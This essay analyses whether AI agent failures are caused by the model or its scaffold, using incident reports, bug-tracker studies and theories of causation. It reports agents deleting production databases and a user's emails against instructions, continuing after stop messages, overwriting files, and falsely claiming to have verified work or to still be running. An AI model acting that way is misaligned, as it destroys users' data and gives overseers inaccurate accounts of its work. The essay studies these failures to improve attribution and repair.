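# When an AI agent's failure cannot be blamed on the model or the scaffold alone

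## What is being asked when people blame the model or the scaffold?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task, such as repairing a program or sorting an inbox, in many small steps chosen by a language model. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. Ordinary software around it prepares the text it reads, runs the commands it proposes, stores the results and limits what the system can access. Engineers call this software the scaffold, or harness. When an agent destroys data or does something its user forbade, people usually ask whether the model or the scaffold was to blame.

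Amazon and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about what caused a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relayed the newspaper's report that one of Amazon's own AI coding tools had chosen this drastic step. The tools had operator-level permissions, and no rule required a second engineer to review their changes. Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It also called the outage very limited and denied that a second outage reported by the newspaper had affected AWS. The two accounts of the tool and its permissions are compatible, though, since the tool could have proposed something drastic and loose permissions could have let it through. The dispute is over which of these to call the cause. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on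 Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* framed it as a question of who or what is responsible when something goes wrong.

### How an agent works

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, represent an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness, which they divide into six parts. An observation interface turns raw signals, such as terminal output or screenshots, into something the model can read. A context manager selects what enters the model's input. A control loop schedules steps, retries and the stopping point, and an action interface turns the model's output into real operations. The remaining parts are a store for files and records, and a layer of checks that includes tests, permission gates and rollback. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, instead divide the same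 software into seven layers, with logging as a separate layer.

A run of an agent is a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do, the current folder and finally the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, for example a command that lists the files in a folder.
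3. If the model requested a tool call, the scaffold runs it.
4. The scaffold appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

Guo and colleagues stress that a model's proposal is not yet an executed action, and that the scaffold can check, reject or repair it first. When an agent deletes a file, the model produces text requesting the deletion, and other software carries it out.

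Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, put the cycle into equations. At step t the agent receives an observation xₜ and holds a memory mₜ. Leaving aside the equations for reasoning and planning, the step runs as follows:

- cₜ = φ(xₜ, mₜ): the agent retrieves the relevant context cₜ from memory.
- uₜ ∼ π(· | plan, rₜ, cₜ): it selects an action uₜ, given its plan, its reasoning rₜ and the context.
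- oₜ ∼ T(· | uₜ): a tool executes the action and returns a result oₜ.
- mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ): the agent updates its memory with hₜ, the record of this step.

In most agents the model supplies π, while the scaffold supplies φ, T and ψ. The sign ∼ stands for a random draw, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. In the last equation, the result of each step feeds into the next, so a bad choice by the model at step 5 becomes part of what the scaffold feeds back at step 6, and an omission by the scaffold at step 6 can affect every choice the model makes afterwards.

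Omissions happen easily in an agent's memory. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Bolin explains that when a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces the full history with a shorter list of items, and the model no longer has whatever that list leaves out.

Permissions can be written instructions or enforced limits, and the two are easy to confuse. Codex, for example, puts a message into the prompt that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user first. A sandbox (a closed-off area in which commands run) or the access rights of a password or token can enforce limits. Written instructions work only if the model receives and follows them, while access rights apply whatever the model proposes. Enforcement can still have gaps. For example, the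 Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from other suppliers need their own guardrails.

The border between model and scaffold is partly a matter of convention. In an early version of Codex's compaction, the scaffold instructed the model to write the summary. Codex also ships with instructions specific to each model, so swapping the model changes part of the prompt too. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends letting the model write code that calls several tools in sequence, which moves decisions about the order of work from the scaffold to the model. A workable convention is to count only the trained network as the model, and everything that arranges its input and handles its output as the scaffold. Compaction then belongs to the scaffold, even where a model writes the summary. Engineers test configurations, each consisting of one model,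 one scaffold and the scaffold's settings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

### Three questions in one

"Was it the model or the scaffold?" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

Sometimes people are asking what caused a single failure on a particular run. The evidence is the transcript, which records everything the model produced and every tool call the scaffold ran, and the state of the world after the run. The two can conflict, as when an agent reports that it has booked a flight but the airline's database contains no reservation.

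At other times people want to know what drives the failure rate across many runs. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, so the agent is more likely than not to fail at least once, and each failure will have its own sequence of events. The failure rate is a property of the whole configuration, and changing the scaffold can change it substantially. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and 61.6% once it could filter the output of its own tools. The difference is good evidence that the scaffold affects how often this model fails, but it doesn't show whether filtering would have corrected a particular wrong answer.

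A measured rate also depends on the test. Engineers who audited Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the grading software checked only one location. An agent could fail such a task even if neither its model nor its scaffold was at fault.

The remaining question is who should change something, and cost and authority matter as much as causes in answering it. Chen and colleagues observe that improving the harness is often more practical than modifying the model, because retraining a model is expensive. That is a reason to work on the scaffold even when the model contributed to the failure, but it doesn't show that the model played no part.

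The loss of a database at PocketOS in 2026 shows how these questions differ. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that the founder blamed both the coding agent Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the infrastructure of Railway, which hosted the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the agent had no instruction to delete a database but treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. It found an access token for the whole account on the user's machine. Railway's programming interface then ran the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it, although the same action on Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period. Railway has since recovered the data.

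Abdelwahab works for a party to the dispute, so his description of the agent's reasoning deserves some caution. He says the agent's choice played a large part in causing the failure, but the changes he announces are all on Railway's side. Railway added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and plans to make each token's scope clearer. This is consistent with his account, because Railway cannot retrain Claude but can change its own software within a week. Blaming "the scaffold" in this case also doesn't identify who should act, because several parties were responsible for parts of it. Cursor built the agent, Railway built the interface and the token's permissions, and the token was on a customer's machine.

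Amazon's reply to the Financial Times addresses all three questions. "User error" explains the single event. The statement that the same problem could occur with any developer tool, or with manual action, is about a whole class of failures. The new requirement of peer review for access to production systems addresses who should change something. Readers confuse these questions if they treat the new requirement as an admission that the event was not user error, or treat user error as a reason not to add the requirement.

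### What "ill-posed" means

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced three conditions for a well-posed mathematical problem. A solution must exist, it must be unique, and it must be stable, which means that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. A problem that breaks any of these conditions is ill-posed.

Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar from its present distribution is a well-posed problem, but working out the temperatures an hour ago from the temperatures now is ill-posed. Heat flow evens out differences, so very different past temperatures produce almost identical present ones, and a tiny measurement error can completely change the reconstruction.

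Calling a question of blame "ill-posed" is an analogy with mathematics, and no theorem carries over. Nobody has defined a distance between two ways of asking about an agent's failure, and the answer cannot change gradually from "the model" to "the scaffold". Here, a question is ill-posed if, as asked, it has no answer, has several equally good answers, or has an answer that flips when someone asks the question slightly differently, for instance by comparing the model with a different alternative model. What counts as a slight difference is a matter of judgement, and a critic can fairly challenge it.

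An ill-posed question can still be meaningful. Mathematicians often make an ill-posed problem solvable by adding information, such as a limit on how uneven the earlier temperatures could have been. Similarly, a question about blame may become answerable once the person asking it says what they are comparing.

### An invented case: the deleted database

The running example is an invented case. A developer asks a coding agent to delete databases left over from old tests. She tells it at the start not to touch production, the live system that customers use. After some hours the context window is nearly full, so the scaffold compacts the conversation into a summary that omits this rule. The agent then finds a database whose name does not show whether it is a test copy or the live one. The model proposes deleting it, and the scaffold runs the command, which deletes the production database.

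Four conditions hold together in this run:

- **M**: the model goes ahead when it is unsure, instead of stopping to ask.
- **C**: context compaction dropped the rule "do not touch production".
- **P**: the access token permits deletion.
- **A**: no confirmation step exists between the proposed deletion and its execution.

M is a disposition of the model, a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of context. C, P and A belong to the scaffold. By stipulation, the deletion happens because all four conditions hold, and if any one were absent, the database would have survived the run.

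A variant keeps M, P and A the same and changes only how the rule disappeared. The scaffold stores standing rules in a notes file, and the conversation contains a reference to that file. Compaction drops the reference (**C1**), and an unrelated clean-up routine empties the file (**C2**). Either loss alone would have kept the rule from the model.

All of the ingredients are plausible. The PocketOS deletion had close counterparts of M, P and A. Summer Yue's account, which Willison reproduces on his weblog, provides an example of C. She had told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. Her large inbox triggered compaction, which by her account lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting. It continued despite three messages telling it to stop. The loss of the original instruction doesn't obviously explain why it continued; the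 model may have received the messages and carried on, or the loop may not have delivered them in time. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies the same weakness by adding synthetic constraints to public datasets, and warns that an agent may make tool calls its user had explicitly forbidden once compaction has dropped the constraint.

### The thesis and its rival

The thesis to be tested is that, for many failures like this one, the question "was it the model or the scaffold?" is ill-posed. The failure required both a disposition of the model and a particular arrangement of the scaffold, and the question either has no single answer or has one that depends on what the failure is compared with. The thesis does not cover failures that are plainly due to the model alone or the scaffold alone, and a good theory should let us identify those.

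The rival view is that every failure has a root cause, and that an investigator who lists four conditions has stopped too early and should keep asking why until one fault explains the rest. Much research on agents rests on a similar assumption. Qi and colleagues write of cascading errors that obscure "the original root cause" and of the difficulty of finding the decisive step, which presupposes that such a step exists. Chen and colleagues built HarnessFix, which traces failed runs to responsible steps and then to the flawed part of the harness. They report that its repairs improved performance on four benchmarks by 6.3% to 18.4% over the original harnesses.

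HarnessFix would be unlikely to produce useful repairs so regularly if the root causes it looked for did not exist. Its success shows that the flaws it found were worth fixing. But because it edits only the harness and leaves the model unchanged, the result doesn't show whether a different model would have avoided the same failures in the unrepaired harness.

If the rival view is right, people disagree about the deleted database because they lack information, and complete logs with unlimited reruns would end the disagreement. But if the thesis is right, two investigators could share every log, agree on the outcome of every rerun, and still disagree about what to blame, without either being mistaken.

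## Which failures appear only when a model and a scaffold meet?

The deleted-database example simply assumed that the failure needed both the model and the scaffold. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) looks for real failures of this kind in public bug reports. It calls a bug "agent-reactive" if it occurs only when a particular response from the model triggers an abnormal reaction from the agent. Inspecting only the model's output, or only the scaffold's code, may not explain such a failure. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a reason to test models and harnesses together.

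The bug reports come from four open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users report problems as "issues". Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI are finished coding agents that run from the command line, and each uses its own company's models by default. LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks that developers use to build their own agents with any model they choose. The researchers filtered 32,373 issues down to 3,037 that had attracted engagement, then read these by hand and found 255 agent-reactive bugs. Two of the researchers labelled each bug independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

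Agent-reactive bugs made up 8.4% of the engaged issues, and many of the others were probably ordinary engineering mistakes. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and traced 37.3% of them to errors in programming interfaces, integration or configuration. They also decided that a model's inherent inaccuracies are not essentially bugs, and noted that users rarely report them. Issue trackers are therefore a poor guide to how failures divide between models, scaffolds and combinations of the two, and 8.4% is not an estimate of the share of all agent failures that are joint.

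Another weakness of the labels is that the researchers relied on what users and developers wrote to infer that a failure depended on both components. They did not rerun the task with another model or a changed scaffold. The inference is easy for some reports, because the error message shows exactly where the code failed to handle the model's output. It takes more interpretation for others, such as a report that an agent ignored an instruction.

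### What users saw, and what set it off

The most common symptom was a silent error, which appeared in 108 of the 255 issues. The session continues and the output looks normal, so the user can discover the error only by checking tool logs or files. In one Codex issue, the agent claimed to have verified its work with DevTools, a set of browser inspection tools, but the user had never given it access to them and the scaffold had no record of such a call. Another 71 issues were crashes. In 34, the session continued but displayed a raw error message, in 33 the agent repeated the same useless action, and in 9 it hung.

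Three kinds of model behaviour triggered 70% of the bugs:

- The model ignored an instruction while still producing acceptable-looking output (67 issues).
- It called a real tool but supplied an argument that the tool or the scaffold could not handle (62).
- Its output did not match the format that the scaffold's parser expected (49).

The rest were valid actions that the scaffold could not execute properly (23), fabricated statements (20), empty responses (12), context that had grown too long (11), and calls with nonexistent tools or arguments (11).

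Ignored instructions and fabrications usually led to silent errors, in 54 of 67 issues and 18 of 20 respectively. The scaffold raises no exception in these cases because fluent text passes all its checks. The other behaviours usually break one of the scaffold's rules, and what the user sees then depends on how the scaffold reacts. Users are more likely to miss silent errors than any other kind, so the count of 108 may understate how common they are relative to crashes.

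### Three failures, step by step

Codex issue 5957 is close to condition C of the invented case. A long session triggered automatic compaction, and the summary left out file edits the agent had already made. With no record of these edits in its context, the model made a new plan instead of continuing from them.

A user on OpenAI's forum describes the same pattern in *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*. If the user explicitly asks Codex to review the earlier work, it can inspect the files and history, reconstruct where the task stood, and resume correctly. This is one person's report, but it suggests that the summary's omission was not enough to cause the failure by itself. A model that checked the files before planning might have recovered, and so might the model that failed, if its scaffold had told it to check after every compaction.

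Compaction is not rare, at least in Codex. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington site that analyses logs of coding agents, found at least one compaction in 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions and 4.4% of 5,319 Claude sessions. Most of the Codex compactions began automatically in the middle of the agent's work, after a tool returned a result. These figures are for compactions, not failures, so they show only how often such an omission could occur.

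In Gemini-CLI issue 3037, the model did nothing wrong when it sent the scaffold a request to commit some changes, which means saving them to the project's history with a short message. The message contained backticks, which programmers routinely put around the names of functions and files. The scaffold passed the message to the version-control program git through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell runs the text between backticks as a command and replaces it with the command's output. If the message were "Fix \`parse_date\`", the shell would find no command called parse_date and would pass git only the word "Fix". In the reported case, the text between the backticks disappeared in this way.

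The issue counts as agent-reactive because a model that never wrote backticks would never have exposed the fault. But the study attributes the failure to how the harness handled a valid string, and an engineer could reasonably call it simply a scaffold bug. A failure can depend on both components even when only one is defective. A list of joint failures is therefore not enough to show that the question of blame is ill-posed, since some of them are clearly the fault of one component.

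Codex issue 13491 is harder to assign. It involves an orchestrator, an agent that delegates parts of its task to other agents:

1. The orchestrator calls a tool that creates a sub-agent, with a setting that gives the sub-agent a copy of the orchestrator's context.
2. The scaffold copies that context and appends a handoff message, which tells the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its new task.
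3. The sub-agent treats the inherited context as instructions for itself and ignores the handoff message.
4. Since the inherited context is about delegating work, the sub-agent tries to create sub-agents of its own, and the pattern can repeat.

Both the model and the scaffold contributed to this failure, although the study's category for it, ignored instructions, suggests that only the model was at fault. The model did disregard the handoff message, but the scaffold had given it a long set of somebody else's instructions and relied on one message at the end to cancel them. The failure would have been avoided if the model had given the last message more weight or if the scaffold had passed on only the new task.

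A scaffold could also limit the damage from the misreading without preventing it. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a limit on how deeply agents may nest, which by default lets an agent create a sub-agent but stops that sub-agent from creating another. OpenAI warns that a higher limit can turn broad instructions to delegate into "repeated fan-out", which uses more tokens, time and computing resources. Under the default limit, a sub-agent could still mistake the orchestrator's instructions for its own, but it could not create more sub-agents as a result.

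### The same behaviour with different results

The 62 issues with unexpected tool arguments give the clearest evidence that the scaffold shapes the failure. The model's behaviour is of the same kind throughout, but the most common symptom differs from project to project:

| Project | Issues | Most common symptom | What the scaffold often does with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 12 | Crash (11) | Passes on the underlying Python exception |
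| Gemini-CLI | 29 | Retry loop (13) | Returns the error to the model, which can try again |
| CrewAI | 7 | Raw error message (5) | Shows the Python error as the tool's output |

In CrewAI issue 668, the model called a tool for asking another agent a question but left out the required name of that agent, the "coworker". The scaffold set the name to None, Python's value for "nothing", and ran the tool anyway. The tool then tried to check how the name began, which can't be done with None, and the user saw the raw error "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'". The message is accurate but leaves out that the coworker's name was missing.

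A reasonable design can lead to a retry loop. In Gemini-CLI issue 5629, the user asked for an edit, and the model tried to replace text that did not exactly match anything in the file. The tool reported that it had found no occurrences. The model reread the file, requested another edit with the same problem, and continued until it reached the iteration limit or the user closed the session. Returning an error to the model is useful only if the model can correct itself instead of repeating the mistake.

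Overlong context also causes different failures in different cases. In Codex 5957, it led to a plausible but mistaken plan. In CrewAI issue 3843, the user wanted one database record but the agent retrieved ten thousand, so the next request to the model exceeded the context window and crashed the agent.

These comparisons rest on small numbers, and they don't hold the model fixed. LangChain users choose their own models, so part of the difference between projects could come from the models. For example, mismatched output formats are concentrated in LangChain and CrewAI and less common in Codex and Gemini-CLI, which the study suggests were designed together with their default models. The most discussed issue in the collection, LangChain 1358, came from a user who plugged in flan-t5-xl. This model replied in ordinary conversational text, while the parser expected labelled lines for the model's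 thought and chosen action. Separating the model's influence from the scaffold's requires running the same models in several scaffolds. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) did this in *Pairing Matters* and found that the dominant kind of failure changes with the pairing.

### Who should repair it?

Users directed their efforts at the scaffold in 168 of the 255 issues, or 66%. In 114 of these, a user had written a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. In another 49, users complained about the scaffold, and in 5 they complained about both the scaffold and the model. Users blamed only the model in 7 issues and took no position in the remaining 80.

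Users can propose changes to an open-source scaffold but not to the model behind Codex, so someone who thought the model was mainly at fault might still write a pull request. We therefore can't conclude that two thirds of users thought the scaffold had caused the failure. Apart from the pull requests, 54 issues contain an explicit complaint about the scaffold.

Developers were much less definite. They merged a scaffold fix in 62 issues (24%) and attributed the problem to the model in 39 (15%). In 116 (46%) they responded without doing either, for example by asking for more information or closing a pull request. In the other 38 no developer took part. Even when a user had submitted a fix, developers merged one in only 43 of 114 issues.

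Users and developers rarely disagreed directly. A user pointed to the scaffold and a developer to the model in only 19 issues (7%), and in 15 of those the user had complained without writing a fix. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted any issue with a merged scaffold fix as a scaffold repair, even if a developer had also blamed the model in the discussion. Where developers took no clear position, nobody can tell whether they disagreed. Still, people usually left open the question of where to make the repair rather than arguing over it.

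Developers' responses varied with what the model had done:

| Model behaviour | Issues | Scaffold fix merged | Model blamed | No clear position | No developer reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 | 22 | 24 | 10 |
| Unexpected tool argument | 62 | 22 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Wrong output format | 49 | 18 | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Valid action, scaffold could not cope | 23 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
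| Fabricated statement | 20 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Empty response | 12 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Context too long | 11 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Nonexistent tool or argument | 11 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Most merged fixes concern errors that software can detect with a simple check, such as a missing argument or a badly formatted reply. A scaffold has no comparably simple check for whether a model has followed an instruction or told the truth, and for these failures, developers blamed the model more often than they merged a fix. This suggests that developers who blame the model sometimes mean that they don't know how to catch the failure in code. But this isn't the whole explanation. When the model's action was valid and the scaffold could not handle it, developers never blamed the model, yet they merged a fix in only 2 of 23 issues.

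Ignored instructions also produced 10 of the 19 direct disagreements. In Codex issue 5807, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the scaffold record the file's version and check it before applying the model's edits. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this, and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In Codex issue 10828, the agent said it was still working and would return results when finished, but its turn had already ended and it did no further work. A user asked for a notification whenever a run stops unexpectedly. The developer replied that there was little to do except improve the model through training.

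In issue 10828, the two proposals are compatible. Better training might stop the model from announcing work that it will not do, and a notification would tell the user that the run had ended even if the announcement was false. The user and the developer disagree about what to change, but may well agree about what happened. In issue 5807, by contrast, the developer says the team had tried the scaffold-side fix. If version checks did fail, their failure is evidence about which fixes work, although the developer's short reply doesn't explain how they failed.

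The fixes that developers merged fall into a few patterns. Some validate a tool call before running it, as when Gemini-CLI began rejecting requests to read a file whose path was undefined. Others make the parser more tolerant. One LangChain component prompted the model to answer YES or NO, and developers changed its parser to accept "Not relevant (NO)". Other fixes add a reminder of the required format to the prompt, check tool names against the list of existing tools, or guard against infinite loops.

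A line of code that makes a parser accept "Not relevant (NO)" can be seen as repairing a parser that was too strict or as accommodating a model that didn't follow instructions. *Ecdysis* (2026), which presents a method for improving harnesses automatically, calls the first "harness-level repair" and the second "model-specific accommodation". It notes that a single failure gives limited evidence about which is needed, and proposes that failures recurring across different tasks point more strongly to the harness. This hypothesis doesn't settle a single case, and a model's own habits can also recur across tasks.

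Developers also hesitate because the model's responses vary randomly, which makes these bugs hard to reproduce. For example, workarounds for CrewAI issue 668 helped some users but failed for others. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) automates the search for reproducible cases and has collected 200. It classifies all of them as harness bugs, but notes that such failures often appear only in particular execution states and interaction contexts.

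*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* recommends recording the model's troublesome response and replaying it in tests, so developers don't have to wait for the model to produce it again. For issue 3037, a developer would feed the scaffold the same commit message with its backticks and check whether git received the full text. Such a test can show that a change to the scaffold would have prevented the failure, but not what would have happened with a different model, because it keeps the model's response fixed.

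## Does asking what would have happened otherwise single out one cause?

What another model would have done at the same point is a counterfactual question, meaning a question about what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have all used such questions to define causation. If one of their definitions identified a single cause of the deleted database, "was it the model or the scaffold?" would have an answer after all.

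### The but-for test

By the but-for test, X caused the failure if the failure would not have happened without X. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, made this precise. He ranked alternative ways the world could have been by their overall similarity to the actual world. The failure depends on X if some world with neither X nor the failure is closer to the actual world than any world that lacks X but still has the failure. One event causes another if a chain of such dependences leads from the first to the second.

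All four conditions in the deleted-database example pass the but-for test, so the test gives four causes, one in the model and three in the scaffold. If the model had stopped to ask (no M), the developer would have told it to leave the database alone. If compaction had kept the rule (no C), the model would not have touched a database that might be the live one. With a narrower access token (no P), the server would have refused the command, and with a confirmation step (no A), the developer would have declined.

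Lewis was defining what it takes to be one of the causes of an event, and he did not expect there to be only one. He observed that people often call one of them "the" cause because it is abnormal, under human control, or what they want to talk about, but he wrote that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination".

The developer's request is a fifth cause by this test, since without it no agent would have been looking for old databases. Condition A, the missing confirmation step, is an absence, and if it counts as a cause, so do a missing delay before deletion, a missing second reviewer and every other absent safeguard that would have saved the data. Lewis confined his 1973 analysis to events, but Baltimore (2011) notes that he counted absences as causes, and calls the worry that Lewis's list of causes is too long "profligate causation".

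The but-for test also explains why asking "why?" repeatedly need not lead to one root cause. The command ran because the model proposed it, the token allowed it and nothing stopped it. The model proposed it because it tended to go ahead when unsure and no longer had the rule. It had lost the rule because compaction dropped it, and compaction happened because the session was long. Most of these "why?" questions have more than one answer. An investigator who reaches a single root cause has followed one answer at each step, and a colleague who followed different answers would reach another root cause without making a mistake.

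### Two faults that were each enough

In the variant of the example, restoring only the reference to the notes file (C1) or only the file's contents (C2) would not have given the model the rule. So neither C1 nor C2 passes the but-for test, though the lost rule mattered as much as before. This is a case of overdetermination, because either fault alone was enough to keep the rule from the model.

Lewis's chains don't help, because the next event, the model's lack of the rule, doesn't depend on either fault by itself. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinions about them to test his theory against. An engineering team can't set them aside so easily. If different groups maintain compaction and the clean-up routine, each can truthfully say that its bug made no difference. An investigation that relied on this test would find fault with a memory system that had one of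 the bugs, but not with a system that had both.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, started from sets of conditions instead. Experts who blame a house fire on a short circuit know that the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. A fire could also have started without a short circuit, for example from an overturned stove. The short circuit is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire. Mackie calls such a part an INUS condition, after the initials of those four words. "Necessary" here means only that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, restates a later version of the theory using the clearer word "non-redundant".

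M, C, P and A are all INUS conditions of the original deletion. Together they were enough, none was redundant, and the database could have been lost in other ways, for example through a disk failure. Mackie added that a statement of the form "X caused the failure" often makes four claims:

1. X is at least an INUS condition of the failure.
2. X was present.
3. The other members of its sufficient set were present.
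4. No other sufficient set was present, except sets that also contain X.

In the variant, C1 and C2 both fail on the last claim, because two sufficient sets were present, {M, C1, P, A} and {M, C2, P, A}, and each factor is missing from one of them. M, P and A belong to both sets and pass. Mackie gives an example from cricket in which a wicket-keeper who also bats well is injured. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. The loss of either his batting or his wicket-keeping would have been enough to cost the team the match, but the injury caused both losses, so we can still say that it caused the defeat.

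Mackie thought his result for cases like C1 and C2 matched ordinary speech. When two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment, people hesitate to say that either bullet caused his death. He concluded that the ordinary concept of causation does not clearly cover such cases, and that we are free to add a rule under which each bullet counts as a cause.

Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed a test with that effect for the law of civil wrongs. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he built on Mackie and on the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, and defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, described his work as the most successful and influential in its area in recent years. The NESS test has no counterpart to Mackie's fourth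 claim. The set {M, C1, P, A} was enough for the deletion whether or not the file was empty, and the other three would not have been enough without C1, so C1 is a cause. By the same reasoning C2 is also a cause, which brings the variant's total to five.

Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* also addresses the puzzle about absences. In Wright's view, an absence usually contributes to a result because a process that would have prevented the result fails. A confirmation step is such a process, and A is its absence. This explains how a missing step can be a cause, but it doesn't shorten the list of causes, since a missing delay contributes in the same way.

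Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, treat the but-for test as a corollary of this approach that works only when the outcome isn't overdetermined. They also separate causation from legal responsibility. On their view, someone whose wrongful act caused a loss may still escape liability if the loss would almost certainly have happened anyway from a cause nobody was responsible for. The two engineering groups' excuse is about responsibility, a question that comes after causation, so it doesn't show that their bugs played no causal part.

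### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Computer scientists have a more formal version. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2005, begin with a causal model: a list of variables and an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of the others. Values from outside the model fix the background. (A causal model is a diagram or set of equations that an investigator writes, and has nothing to do with the language model.) Writing 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and D for the deletion, the original example and its variant become:

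- D = M ∧ C ∧ P ∧ A
- D = M ∧ (C1 ∨ C2) ∧ P ∧ A

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". To find out what would have happened without C1, the investigator sets C1 to 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates D.

A condition X is an actual cause of D if it meets three clauses:

- **AC1:** X and D both happened.
- **AC2:** Under some permitted arrangement of the other variables, changing X prevents D.
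- **AC3:** X contains nothing superfluous. Without this clause, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The difficulty is deciding which arrangements AC2 should permit. The 2005 version lets the investigator set other variables to values they did not actually have. To keep almost anything from counting as a cause, it also requires that D still happen when X keeps its actual value and any of those changes are made. To test C1, we set C2 to 0, as if the clean-up routine had spared the file. The deletion then happens if C1 = 1 and does not if C1 = 0, so C1 is a cause. Swapping C1 and C2 in this test shows that C2 is also a cause.

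*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened AC2 so that other variables may be frozen only at their actual values. C2 was actually 1, and while it stays at 1, no change to C1 saves the database. Changing both to 0 does save it, and both changes are needed. The cause is therefore the pair "C1 and C2", and each fault is only part of a cause.

For the variant, the tests compare as follows:

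| Test | M, P and A | C1 and C2 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for (Lewis) | Each is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Four claims (Mackie) | Each is a cause | Neither is a cause, though both are INUS conditions |
| NESS (Wright) | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| 2005 definition (Halpern and Pearl) | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| 2015 definition (Halpern) | Each is a cause | Together they are one cause |

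The agreement in the middle column follows from Halpern's proof that anything that passes the but-for test counts as a cause under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. M, P and A all pass that test, so none of these refinements can remove either the model or the scaffold from the list.

More logs would not resolve the disagreement in the right-hand column, because all five tests start from the same facts. Halpern admits he knows no way to argue convincingly that one definition is the right one, and says the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. The 2015 version has the one advantage of distinguishing two faults that were each enough to cause the failure from two faults that were both needed. Under the 2005 version, each fault is "a cause" in both situations.

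### When one cause gets there first

Preemption is similar to overdetermination, but one potential cause acts before the other can. Suppose a language model sends a command that deletes a database at 14:00. The scaffold has a clean-up job that would have deleted the same database at 14:05, but by the time it runs there is nothing left to delete. Without the model's command, the job would have deleted the database anyway, so the command fails the but-for test even though it deleted the database.

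One response is to describe the failure more narrowly. Lewis distinguished the death Socrates actually died from any other death he might have died. Similarly, we can describe the failure as "the deletion at 14:00", which would not have happened without the command. But the developer cares that her data is gone, and keeping it for five more minutes would have helped her little.

Lewis's main solution traces a chain of dependence from cause to effect. It works if issuing the command immediately cancels the clean-up job. If the command had then got lost on its way to the server, the database would have survived, because the job would already have been cancelled. So the loss depends on the command's arrival, and the arrival depends on the model's issuing it. But if the job is merely scheduled for later, the chain breaks, because the job would delete the database at 14:05 even if the 14:00 command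 were lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption eventually led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of his theory.

Halpern handles the late job by adding variables. In his standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A causal model that contains only the two throws cannot distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. Once it also contains "Billy's rock hits the bottle", the investigator can freeze that variable at its actual value, 0, and see that without Suzy's throw the bottle stays whole. Similarly, if the investigator freezes "the clean-up job deletes the database" at 0 and removes the model's command, the database survives. The command is therefore a cause, but the clean-up job is not, because removing the job while the command is in place changes nothing.

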